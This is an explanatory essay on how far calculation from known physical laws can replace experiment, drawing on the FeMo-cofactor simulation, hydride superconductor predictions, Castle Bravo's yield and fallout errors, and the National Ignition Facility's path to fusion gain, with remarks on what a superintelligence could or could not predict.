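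A recent calculation shows that a real case can be much easier to compute than people feared. Bacteria use an enzyme called nitrogenase to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The reaction takes place at the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and a carbon atom. Many researchers thought its electrons were too entangled for ordinary computers to handle, and a simplified model of it became a standard target for quantum computing. The goal was to find the model's lowest energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, known as chemical accuracy, but one earlier calculation had an estimated error of 63 kilocalories per mole. Accuracy matters because an error of just 1.4 kilocalories per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted speed about tenfold at room temperature.

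Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, reached that accuracy with ordinary computers. They realised that the model had a huge number of competing states but that each was fairly simple by itself, so the task was mostly to rank them. They started with 78,750 rough guesses, kept 840, and ran slower, more accurate calculations on those. Two quite different methods then gave lowest energies that differed by about 0.6 kilocalories per mole.

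The breakthrough was an insight about the problem, which supports the view that a superintelligence could find shortcuts others have missed. But the final figures still relied on extrapolation, with a cautious error estimate of about 1.3 kilocalories per mole. The model also simplified the enzyme, and when Zhai and colleagues moved to larger, more realistic models, three families of states remained close in energy. To rule out one of the three, they needed results from an experiment in which chemists had labelled particular iron atoms.

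### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* for a broader limit, computational irreducibility, that would apply even to systems with very simple laws. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result with much less work than following it step by step.

His best-known example, rule 30, uses a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0, the cell's next value is the current value of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise, it is the opposite of that value. If the first row is a single 1 among zeros, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The pattern soon looks random, even though the rule is simple.

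Wolfram believes that most complex processes in nature have equal computational power, so no reasoner can systematically predict their outcomes in fewer steps than the processes themselves take. This is a hypothesis, and he doesn't offer a proof. He also says that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, which are features that can be predicted with little computation. For example, nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but we can predict that its pressure will double if we squeeze it into half the space at the same temperature. He thinks science succeeds by finding such pockets, and that AI may help find more.

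He tested this with a neural network of about 800,000 parameters, trained on 32 million examples of a similar row of cells. Given the first half of a pattern, the network continued the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the network was small and was not given the rule, whereas a system that worked out the rule could apply it to continue the pattern.

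We also can't infer from irreducibility whether a particular quantity, such as a band gap, lies inside a pocket of reducibility. Density functional theory is one such pocket, and physicists didn't know about it until 1964. Where there is no pocket, a researcher who knows the laws can still simulate every step if a computer can handle that many. When it can't, the most practical way to get the answer is usually to make the material and measure it.

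### Machine learning and quantum computers

Researchers hope to narrow the computation gap further in several ways, which differ in the data they need.

Some researchers train a neural network to supply the unknown part of the density functional. Microsoft trained Skala, announced in 2025, on the energies of many small molecules, which researchers had calculated with a much slower but more accurate method. This gives the strong claim some support, because the training data came from calculations rather than laboratories, and a superintelligence with enough computing power could generate more. But the slow methods only work for small systems, so applying such a functional to an unfamiliar solid requires extrapolation.

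Other networks predict a material's properties directly. Großmann and colleagues warn that these usually learn from DFT results, so better networks may only reproduce DFT's mistakes more faithfully. They suggest retraining the networks on a smaller set of more accurate results, but even a small set can take a lot of computing time to produce. *Accurate GW frontier orbital energies of 134 kilo molecules* (2023) used 7.4 million processor hours, or about 55 per molecule. *Deep Learning GW Quasiparticle Hamiltonians for Many-Body Excited-State Electronic Structure at Scale* (2026) applies deep learning to GW itself, with the aim of handling larger systems.

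A neural wavefunction can be trained without examples of correct answers. The network takes the positions of all the electrons and returns the value of Ψ. In quantum mechanics, no wavefunction has an energy below the true minimum, so training can keep adjusting the network to lower the energy, and a lower result is always closer to that minimum. DeepMind's FermiNet, published in 2020, worked this way. One of the larger molecules in its first tests, bicyclobutane, has 30 electrons, two more than titotal's salt example. The network avoided storing 10⁹⁰ numbers by learning a compact formula for them, but training it for a single molecule took a lot of computation.

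A quantum computer would also need no library of answers, because its parts obey the same equation as the electrons. But it would need a good starting guess, because the usual algorithm is likely to succeed only if the guess already resembles the true lowest-energy state. Zhai and colleagues obtained such a guess for the FeMo-cofactor model from their calculations on ordinary computers. They compared a recent estimate of 8.6 hours for a quantum computer with an estimate of about 23 hours for a more rigorous version of their own calculation, if it could run at full speed on all of Frontier, an American supercomputer. Both estimates leave out practical difficulties, and neither machine has done its calculation in the estimated time.

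### Superconductors that theorists predicted first

Approximate calculations are already good enough for choosing which materials to make. In the screening process titotal describes, researchers run a quick simulation that discards perhaps 90% of the candidates, then a slower one that discards most of the rest, and make only those that remain. Three rounds that each discarded 90% would cut 1,000 candidates to one. An error of 20% is tolerable because a wrong guess results in one failed experiment.

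The most impressive results are in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below a critical temperature. In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. Light atoms vibrate faster, which tends to raise the critical temperature, and hydrogen is the lightest of all. Neil Ashcroft suggested in 1968 that metallic hydrogen would superconduct at high temperatures, and in 2004 that compounds rich in hydrogen might do so at lower pressures. Progress was slow until computers could search for the right compounds. A typical search has five steps:

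1. Choose the elements, their proportions and the pressure.
2. Generate many possible arrangements of the atoms.
3. Use DFT to let each arrangement settle and to calculate its energy, and build new candidates from the best ones.
4. Check that the winner wouldn't lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds.
5. Calculate how the atoms vibrate and how strongly the vibrations affect the electrons, and from these the critical temperature.

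This is close to a first-principles calculation, which works from basic laws without fitting anything to measurements of the material. The table compares some of the original predictions with later measurements. Temperatures are in kelvin (K), and room temperature is about 295 K. A pressure of 100 gigapascals (GPa) is about a million atmospheres.

| Compound | Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
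| H₃S | 191–204 K at 200 GPa (2014) | 203 K at about 155 GPa, 184 K at 200 GPa (2015) |
| CaH₆ | 220–235 K at 150 GPa (2012) | 215 K at 172 GPa (2022) |
| LaH₁₀ | 274–286 K at 210 GPa (2017) | 250 K at about 180 GPa (2019) |
| LaBeH₈ | 185 K at 20 GPa (2022) | 110 K at 80 GPa (2023) |
| LaSc₂H₂₄ | 296 K at 250 GPa (2024) | up to 298 K at 260 GPa (2025) |

Theorists proposed the superconducting form of each of these compounds before anyone had made it, and most of the predicted temperatures were within about 15% of the measured ones. By contrast, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found the copper-oxide superconductors by experiment in 1986. The same Schrödinger equation governs both kinds of material, but the theory that works for the hydrogen compounds doesn't explain superconductivity in copper oxides.

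The discovery of H₃S was less orderly than it appears in the table. Mikhail Eremets's group in Germany was compressing H₂S, which some theorists had expected to superconduct at about 80 K. The sample superconducted at 203 K because some of it had turned into H₃S, which Defang Duan and colleagues had separately described in 2014.

### What the predictions left out

Theorists made several simplifying assumptions to get these numbers. Mishra, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Anharmonicity and Nonadiabaticity in Hydride Superconductors*, removed two of them one at a time. The first is that atoms vibrate as if they were joined by perfect springs. Hydrogen atoms are so light that quantum effects make them move a long way even at absolute zero, and over such distances the springs stiffen. The second is that electrons respond much faster than the atoms move, which is doubtful when the atoms vibrate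 so quickly. These are the critical temperatures they calculated, in kelvin:

| Compound | Both assumptions | Without perfect springs | Without either | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₃S, 200 GPa | 244 | 196 | 184 | 184 |
| YH₆, 166 GPa | 260 | 233 | 226 | 224 |
| YH₉, 231 GPa | 265 | 244 | 231 | 239 |
| LaBeH₈, 80 GPa | 164 | 163 | 159 | 110 |

With both assumptions, the calculated critical temperature of H₃S is 60 K too high. The 2014 prediction also assumed that atoms vibrate as if joined by perfect springs, so its accuracy was probably partly luck. A cruder formula for the critical temperature would have lowered its result.

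The corrected results for the first three compounds match the measured values very well, but Mishra and colleagues already knew those values and started from crystal structures that experiments had identified. They also had to choose a value for μ*, a number for how strongly the repulsion between electrons opposes pairing, and they used the conventional 0.13. Lowering it to 0.11 raises the calculated transition temperature of YH₉ to 240 K, which is almost exactly right, but it also raises that of YH₆ to 235 K, which is 11 K too high.

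LaBeH₈ is the most informative of the four compounds about whether results can be predicted. By the measures Mishra and colleagues use to judge when the simple theory will fail, it was the least likely to cause a failure. The prediction was still 45% too high, and they don't know why. A superintelligence might find the missing effect by thinking harder, but someone who knew only about the first three compounds would have been far too confident about the fourth.

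The calculations also give little guidance on how to make a compound. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, set out to make LaSc₂H₂₄ by squeezing a lanthanum and scandium alloy with a source of hydrogen between two diamonds and heating it with a laser. According to theory, the compound should be stable above 167 GPa, so they started below 200 GPa. Some of those samples didn't superconduct and others did so only at about 250 K, probably because they contained LaH₁₀ or another compound. About ten more attempts between 200 and 250 GPa also failed. They found by trial and error that the compound formed at around 260 GPa, and its resistance began to fall at temperatures up to 298 K.

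Their evidence is strong in some respects. The resistance dropped to zero, a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature as expected, and X-rays showed the predicted arrangement of metal atoms. But the samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across, which made it hard to test whether they expelled a magnetic field, and X-rays can't locate the hydrogen atoms precisely. Caution is sensible in this field because an earlier claim failed. In 2022 *Nature* retracted a 2020 paper reporting room-temperature superconductivity in a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen. Theorists had struggled to find any structure that could explain the result, so the calculations were a better guide there than the reported measurement.

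The number of failed predictions is hard to estimate because nobody has tried to make most of the compounds. One clear disappointment is YH₁₀, which theorists predicted in 2017 would superconduct above 300 K. Experimenters who compressed yttrium with hydrogen got YH₆ and YH₉ instead, which superconduct at 243 K at most. Li₂MgH₁₆ has a predicted critical temperature of 351 to 473 K, well above room temperature, but it is only metastable, meaning that it can persist even though breaking up would lower its energy. A list of successes like the one above leaves out such cases.

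High pressure remains the main obstacle to using any of these materials. Researchers have made some progress, including a new compound reported in *Superconducting Hydride Mg2RhH6 Experimentally Achieved at Lower Pressure* (2026). In October 2026, Chen and Yildirim predicted in *H2-Like Units and Pressure-Tunable High-Tc Superconductivity in NaH6* that NaH₆ would superconduct at 99 K under 50 GPa. NaH₆ contains pairs of hydrogen atoms that resemble ordinary hydrogen molecules. Specialists had considered such pairs a bad sign, so a search guided by that rule of thumb might have skipped the compound.

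At normal pressure, predictions of superconducting hydrogen compounds are well ahead of experiments. *AI-Driven Discovery of High-Temperature Superconductors via Materials Genome Initiative and High-Throughput Screening* (2025) used machine learning to propose more than 40 that should superconduct at this pressure, some at up to 100 K. When it appeared, nobody had made any of them, and no hydrogen compound had clearly shown high-temperature superconductivity at normal pressure. Because the predictions are already published, trying to make all of them would give a failure rate that nobody could lower by leaving out the failures.

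## Castle Bravo: a nuclear test that exceeded its predicted yield

A wrong prediction about a superconductor costs a laboratory some time and a few samples. In 1954 wrong predictions about a hydrogen bomb exposed hundreds of people to radioactive fallout. The United States detonated the bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March, in a test called Castle Bravo. Planners expected about 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), and got 15, the largest yield of any American test. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.)

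Fallout reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 180 kilometres away, within about five hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, according to *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013). Fallout also landed on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat about 40 kilometres outside the zone that the Americans had closed to shipping. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Many people regard him as the first victim of the hydrogen bomb, though some American doctors attributed his death to his medical treatment.

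Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the errors in predicting the yield and the fallout were separate, contrary to the simpler account that the fallout reached the islands because the bomb was bigger than expected. They worked for a weapons laboratory and a defence agency, and they defend the test's organisers on several points, but they also reproduce many of the original forecasts and messages.

### The yield

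The usual explanation for the yield concerns the lithium in the bomb's fuel. Lithium has two stable isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7, which has one more neutron. The designers supposedly counted on lithium-6 and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. But a fast neutron can break up lithium-7, releasing another neutron and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. If so, the calculation left out a process that mattered, an error called model omission, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the safety of particle colliders, uses Bravo as an example of incomplete modelling for this reason.

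Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. They work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb and has relied more heavily on simulation codes since American nuclear testing ended in 1992. Its modern codes indicate that lithium-7 added little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore, the other American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the prediction failed for another reason, perhaps an error in the equations of state, which describe how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature. They admit that nobody may ever know. The detailed calculations are in an internal report, so outsiders can't easily check them, but the two laboratories' rejection of the lithium-7 explanation is strong evidence against it, especially since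 Los Alamos had long given that explanation itself.

The error may also have been systematic. Castle Romeo, a test later that month, yielded 11 megatons, about triple its forecast according to *The Black Hole Case*. The article attributes that excess to lithium-7 as well. Bates and Chadwick discuss only Bravo.

Physicists could have learned more about lithium-7 before the test. Bates and Chadwick find that by 1954 physicists knew enough about how its nuclei decay to expect the reaction that produces tritium. The first published observation of the reaction appeared on the day of the test. Its estimate of the reaction's likelihood was about a seventh of the modern value, partly because it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, a Los Alamos physicist working mostly from existing data had produced an estimate within 8% of the modern value.

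This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that old observations often contain answers that people have missed. But if the modern simulations are right, someone who had worked out the lithium reaction in February would still have predicted far too low a yield. Like the planet Vulcan, the lithium reaction was not the cause of the surprise it seemed to explain. The explanation survived for decades because the yield had been higher than predicted and a reaction that releases energy had turned out to be more likely than physicists thought, which made the link plausible.

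A safety margin did better than either calculation, even though nobody knew what the error was. On 18 February the designers told the test's organisers that the yield could reach about 15 megatons, a limit "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already assumed a higher limit when deciding how far away aircraft should stay. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths.

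### The fallout

The fallout forecast is a clearer example of a model leaving something out. It relied heavily on Ivy Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in November 1952, after which scientists could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. They inferred that most of the rest was still in the stratosphere, the calm layer of air that begins about 18 kilometres up in the tropics. Volcanic dust from Krakatoa had stayed there for months in 1883.

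For Bravo, planners therefore assumed that dangerous fallout would come from a column of debris 24 kilometres wide, reaching only to the base of the stratosphere. They expected particles to fall at about 1.5 kilometres an hour. At that speed, debris from higher up would take more than 12 hours to land, and by then it would have spread out and lost much of its radioactivity.

The explosion carried pulverised coral into the stratosphere, where the top of the cloud spread until the source of the fallout was about 80 kilometres in radius. Coarse grains then fell quickly. The centre line of the expected fallout passed 72 kilometres from Rongelap. If it did not spread sideways as it fell, debris from the assumed column, 12 kilometres in radius, would have missed the atoll by 60 kilometres, but debris from the actual cloud could reach it.

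The planners had tried to be cautious. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of six, included particles as small as 70 micrometres instead of stopping at 100, and widened the danger area by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But these changes only adjusted numbers already in the model, and none of them allowed for heavy fallout from the stratosphere. The yield margin had worked because it applied to the predicted yield itself, so it could cover an excess from any cause.

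Extrapolation from a smaller test didn't help either. Months before Bravo, a Navy laboratory scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada, which had about 1/5,000 of the yield expected at Bikini. Kunkle and Ristvet reproduce the Navy's map from before the test, which shows the inhabited atolls well clear of the dangerous area. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer, nevertheless claimed later that such a simple calculation would have shown the danger and stopped the test.

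A yield of 6 megatons would probably still have contaminated the islands. Castle Union, a 7-megaton test in April, produced a cloud that was 72 kilometres wide after ten minutes and still growing. Every Castle test at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap. The higher yield made the fallout worse, but the forecast would have been wrong even at 6 megatons.

Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, had warned in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the top of the cloud. The organisers didn't regard it as proven that the stratosphere would trap debris, but they thought particles from that height would land too late to be dangerous.

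Known physics gave a reason to doubt this. A coral grain 70 micrometres wide falls at roughly 1.5 kilometres an hour, but one 500 micrometres wide falls about ten times as fast and would reach the ground from the base of the stratosphere in little more than an hour. Scientists later found grains of that size on Rongelap. A better reasoner could have seen that Krakatoa's fine dust was a poor guide to crushed coral, but would still have needed to know how much coarse material the fireball would lift.

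Scientists could have looked for the missing fallout from Mike without another explosion. After Castle Yankee, in May 1954, they sampled seawater over a large area east of Bikini and mapped where the fallout had landed. Kunkle and Ristvet describe this as the first use of the ocean surface as a fallout trap. A similar survey after Mike might have shown that some of the missing 95% had fallen into the sea.

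### Winds and evacuation

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, blamed the fallout on an unexpected change in the wind. The organisers disagreed, saying the important high-altitude winds had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, in the wrong direction but within the normal error. Planners also knew that light winds lower down might blow towards Rongelap, but they correctly calculated that debris at those heights would travel only a short way east before the trade winds carried it back.

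Decisions about evacuation did more harm. The organisers had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship before Mike, but they evacuated nobody before Bravo, partly because Mike had produced little measurable fallout and partly because budgets were tight.

The response was slow. On Rongerik, near Rongelap, 28 American servicemen ran a weather station with an automatic radiation meter. About eight hours after the explosion, the reading went off the scale. Commanders doubted the reading because a survey aircraft had reported no contamination when they believed it was near Rongerik. The aircraft had changed its route and never passed near there. That evening, commanders requested two more surveys, but their messages sat in the flagship's radio room for about 12 hours.

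A destroyer began evacuating Rongelap at sunrise on 3 March, two days after the test. Doctors estimated that people there had received about 130 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure), over 30 times the limit for the test's own staff. Avoiding this delay required no discovery in physics. Commanders had inferred an aircraft's position from its flight plan and the time elapsed, but a careful reasoner could have asked the crew where they were.

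### Earlier yield forecasts

Before Trinity, the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, Los Alamos scientists bet on the yield. Their bets ranged from zero, meaning complete failure, to 45 kilotons, and the official yield is 21 kilotons. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, bet on 8. Isidor Rabi won with 18, which he reportedly chose because it was the only number left when he arrived. The yield was also difficult to measure, and scientists were still reassessing it in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021).

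The forecast for Mike was much better. The designers expected 10 megatons, with a small chance of 50, and the bomb yielded 10.4. This was impressive for the first device of its kind, but it didn't guarantee an accurate forecast for Bravo, which used a different fuel. A wide range such as Trinity's can accurately reflect uncertainty and be useful for safety, but it is much less useful to someone who needs a new device to work in a particular way on its first attempt.

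### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals, which is safe only if they have thought of the right theory. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence available at the time about as well as the ones they held. He concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

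One of Stanford's main examples is Charles Darwin, who proposed that cells throughout the body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass on traits. On Stanford's reading, Darwin never seriously considered that a parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same inherited material.

Some critics reply that past failures are a poor guide because science now has far more researchers and better methods. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists less willing to explore unusual ideas. A superintelligence might avoid that pressure, unless its training had the same effect.

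Other critics, including the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty, argue that much of an old theory usually survives in its replacement, as Newton's law does in Einstein's theory. This is a good reason to trust current theories in tested regimes, but a weaker one in an untested regime, where an alternative that nobody has thought of could predict something quite different.

Bravo fits Stanford's argument only partly. Predicting the fallout didn't require a new fundamental theory, and Plank had already suggested that debris might fall from the stratosphere. Experts had considered the danger of fallout but given it too little weight. They had also considered several dangers that never materialised at Bikini, including tsunamis from underwater landslides, global cooling from dust, and typhoons set off by the explosions.

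A far better reasoner would probably overlook fewer possibilities, but it couldn't be sure it had considered them all. No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, so a real reasoner has to work from a limited list of hypotheses, and it may have no evidence about a possibility missing from that list.

It could still allow for omissions that it can't name. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, whose work *The Black Hole Case* draws on, recommend including the chance that a safety argument is itself flawed:

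P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation gives a one-in-a-million chance of dangerous fallout. If there is a 5% chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 10% chance of harm if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 200, or 5,000 times the calculated risk. Better reasoning could reduce the 5%, but the reasoner would also have to estimate that figure, and it would have few similar cases to use for a first-of-a-kind action.

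### A test as dangerous as the thing tested

The need for measurements made Bravo more dangerous. Dropping the bomb from an aircraft and exploding it high in the air would have greatly reduced the fallout. The planners rejected this partly because they couldn't drop it accurately enough for their instruments, in a test series where "obtaining information is of paramount importance". They also needed solid ground for the long pipes connecting the bomb to the recording equipment, so they detonated it on a reef. The explosion there threw up far more coarse debris than one on a barge in deep water would have.

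Evacuating the atolls first would have protected the islanders from the immediate fallout even if the forecast was wrong. Laboratory work on lithium and a survey of the sea after the Mike test could have safely provided some of the missing data. But only a full-scale test could measure the bomb's full yield, or the fallout from an explosion of that size on a coral reef.

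## Laser fusion: simulation ahead of the first ignition

American weapons laboratories can no longer check their simulations against full-scale tests like Castle Bravo. But one of them, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, can set off much smaller fusion explosions with a laser at its National Ignition Facility (NIF). In December 2022, one of these explosions released more energy than the laser had delivered. Its 220 micrograms of fuel released about as much energy as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT, so a wrong prediction wastes little more than a target and some laser time.

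Early estimates of the laser energy needed for fusion ignition were far too low. In the 1960s the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls used a pencil and one-dimensional simulations to predict that about 1,000 joules would be enough, as Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recounted at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). The successful shot took two million joules.

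### How the laser ignites the fuel

The fuel is a mixture of tritium and deuterium, another heavy form of hydrogen. The laser pulse lasts about ten billionths of a second:

1. The laser's 192 beams enter a metal can 11 millimetres tall, called a hohlraum, through holes in its ends and heat its inner walls.
2. The walls give off X-rays, which heat a round capsule about 2 millimetres wide in the middle of the can.
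3. The capsule's surface blows off, and the recoil drives the rest of the shell inwards at nearly 400 kilometres per second.
4. The shell squeezes the frozen fuel on its inside to at least 1,000 times its original density and heats the gas at the centre to around 50 million degrees.
5. Nuclei at the centre fuse into helium. The new helium nuclei heat the surrounding fuel, so more of it fuses.

Physicists define ignition as the point when fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses heat, so its temperature runs away. In 1997, an American scientific panel set a stricter standard, a target gain (fusion energy divided by laser energy) above 1. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues (2024) report in *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* that a shot in August 2021 met the physicists' definition with a gain of 0.72. A shot in December 2022 met both standards,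 producing about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 1.5.

A gain above 1 is still far from enough for a power station. Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of Livermore's laser fusion programme, reports in *How ignition and target gain > 1 was achieved in inertial fusion* (2023) that NIF stores 300 to 400 megajoules of electricity for each shot, and only about 0.02 megajoules end up in the fuel.

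### The campaign of 2009 to 2012

When Livermore dedicated NIF in 2009, George Miller, then the lab's director, expected ignition fairly soon after the laser was running. Science News' *Ignition Failed* attributes much of that confidence to simulations with more than a million lines of code, which drew on measurements from hundreds of thermonuclear explosions. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reports that the models predicted 1.8-megajoule pulses would ignite the fuel.

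The campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition. By the end of that year the laser had fired more than 1,100 shots, only some of them attempts at fusion. The targets were supposed to release over a megajoule, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports a best yield of 2.5 kilojoules, about 1/400 as much.

The US Department of Energy had asked outside experts to review the campaign that May. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarises their conclusions. The laser worked very well, but the targets didn't behave as the codes had predicted, which revealed "a significant lack of fidelity in the computer simulations". Pressure in the compressed fuel was a third to a half of what ignition required. The reviewers worried most that the codes were now of limited use even for choosing the next experiment.

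### Why the codes were wrong

Instabilities caused much of the loss in yield. When a light fluid pushes on a heavy one, small ripples at the boundary grow exponentially. This happens inside the hohlraum, where hot, thin gas pushes on a dense shell. If the predicted growth is e⁶ but the exponent is really 7, a ripple grows by a factor of about 1,100 instead of 400, so a modest error in the exponent nearly triples the ripple's size. The ripples mix capsule material into the fuel, where it radiates heat away. Crandall reports that yields dropped sharply once the shell moved faster than 300 kilometres per second, well below the goal of 370.

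Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Three-dimensional simulations of low foot and high foot implosion experiments*, later added the flaws of one real target to a simulation. The shot took place in March 2012, and these were the results:

| What the simulation included | Neutrons produced |
|---|---|
| Perfect capsule and perfectly even X-rays | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Support tent only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
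| All known flaws, in two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| All known flaws, in three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Measured in the experiment | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The tent is a very thin plastic film (45 nanometres thick in the 2022 design) that holds the capsule in place. Everyone knew it was there, but the team recognised how much harm it did only between 2013 and 2016. The gap was mainly in computation, since physicists have known the equations for fluids since the nineteenth century. Even in 2015, simulating the whole capsule in three dimensions in enough detail was at the limit of what the best computers could do. The close match in the table is less impressive than a forecast would be, because Clark and colleagues already knew the result.

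Even the perfect capsule in the first row would have released only about 90 kilojoules, so ripples were only part of the problem. The X-rays also pushed more weakly than the codes predicted. The codes couldn't follow in detail how laser light interacts with the hot gas in the hohlraum, which is another computation gap. They also used a poor description of how the capsule material responds to pressure. Known laws determine that response, as they determine a band gap, but in practice researchers also have to measure it.

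Uneven compression wasted much of the energy that did reach the capsule. If one side of the shell moves faster than the other, some of the energy goes into pushing the fuel sideways. Hurricane finds that the yield rises roughly as the 3.3rd power of the energy that heats the fuel, so wasting 20% of that energy cuts the yield by more than half (0.8³·³ ≈ 0.48). Part of the unevenness came from the laser effects that the codes modeled poorly. The rest came from small differences in the beams and in the thickness of the capsule wall, which vary from shot to shot and are part of the fact gap.

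The causes of a low yield were also hard to tell apart. *Drive Asymmetry, Convergence and the Origin of Turbulence in ICF Implosions* (2023) uses simulations to argue that uneven X-rays alone could push fingers of cold fuel into the hot centre and stir it. A low yield caused this way might look the same as one caused by ripples without detailed measurements of the fuel during compression.

Capsule flaws are the clearest example of missing facts. The team could not have worked out from theory how many pits a particular capsule had, or where. When they moved to larger capsules after 2018, unexpected defects reduced yields until the manufacturers improved the capsules. The capsule for the December 2022 shot had 70 surface pits, compared with 269 for the August 2021 capsule, but it had over 400 specks of a tungsten compound inside, compared with 15 in the earlier one. The team fired the successful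 December shot after scanning only 5% of the shell's volume for hidden holes.

There was hardly any gap in the known physical laws governing ignition. Hurricane says that "no mystery physics obstacle" stood in the way, and that the fuel ignited under roughly the conditions theorists had expected. Theorists had underestimated how hard it would be to produce those conditions with the laser.

### From 2.5 kilojoules to 8.6 megajoules

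Progress came in stages. Callahan (2024) describes a loop in which researchers propose what is limiting the current design, build a new design that addresses it, and improve quickly until something else becomes the limit.

| Period | Best yield | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 2.5 kJ | Plastic capsules designed for high compression |
| 2013–2015 | 25 kJ | Stronger start to the laser pulse, which slows the growth of ripples |
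| 2015–2018 | 55 kJ | Diamond capsules and less gas in the hohlraum |
| 2018–early 2021 | 170 kJ | Larger capsules and better control of symmetry |
| August 2021 | 1.35 MJ | Smaller holes in the hohlraum, thinner filling tube, fewer capsule flaws |
| December 2022 | 3.15 MJ | About 8% more laser energy and a slightly thicker capsule |
| February 2024 | 5.2 MJ | Further increase in laser energy |
| April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | Better capsule and more accurate laser delivery |

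The last figure, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), is the highest yield the laboratory had reported by early 2026. The laser delivered 2.08 megajoules, for a gain of 4.13. An earlier shot with the same target design released only about 5 megajoules.

The December 2022 shot came 13 years after NIF opened and 11 years after the first implosions with the full fuel mixture. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of about ten full-scale attempts a year, or roughly 110 over those 11 years.

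Researchers also improved the codes. They added the tent, the filling tube and surface flaws, ran more of the simulations in three dimensions, and corrected the codes after each shot. In September 2022 the first test of the final design gave 1.2 megajoules, with the hot centre squashed out of shape. The team adjusted a simulation to match that result and used it to work out how to make the compression more even. The simulation predicted that the yield would rise at least 2.5-fold, to 3 megajoules or more, and the next shot gave 3.15. The prediction was accurate, but the team had already tested the design less than three months earlier.

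### Forecasting the December 2022 shot

A separate Livermore group estimated the odds of ignition before the shot. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes the forecast. The group's model put the chance at 74%, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*.

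Kustowski and colleagues, who belong to the same group, explained the method in 2023:

1. Run about 30,000 simulations of the August 2021 design, varying eight inputs such as the amount of mixing and the unevenness of the X-rays.
2. Train a neural network to imitate the simulations, because the next step needs about a million of them.
3. Find which inputs would reproduce the measurements from the August 2021 shot and from each of its repeats.
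4. Use the spread of those inputs to estimate how much conditions vary from shot to shot.
5. Run a few dozen simulations of the new design, retrain the network on them, and apply the same spread.

The repeats of the August 2021 shot were meant to be identical to it, but small differences in the capsules and the laser cut the yield by factors of up to five. Without these repeats, the group would have had little idea how much the new design's success depended on luck.

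The group's 2023 slides put the chance of a gain above 1 at 48% for the December 2022 shot, compared with 74% in the *Science* study. They put it at 7% for the 2021 design. *Predicting fusion ignition*, Imperial College London's announcement of a talk on the work, also says the forecast a week before the shot was around 50%. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues report a 14-fold improvement over the 2021 design, twice what the slides imply. The shot's success can't settle which probability was better, because it favours 74% over 48% by only about 1.5 to 1.

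Later shots provide a little more evidence. Two repeats in 2023 reached gains of 1.9 and 1, and Kustowski and colleagues say that shots at the new laser energy agreed with their predictions. But there were few of these shots, and the forecasts were broad. For one untested design, the model gave an 83% chance of ignition, and the middle half of its predicted yields ran from 2.8 to 7.3 megajoules. Such forecasts are useful for planning a series of experiments, but when a single shot has to succeed, a 48% forecast is no better than a coin toss.

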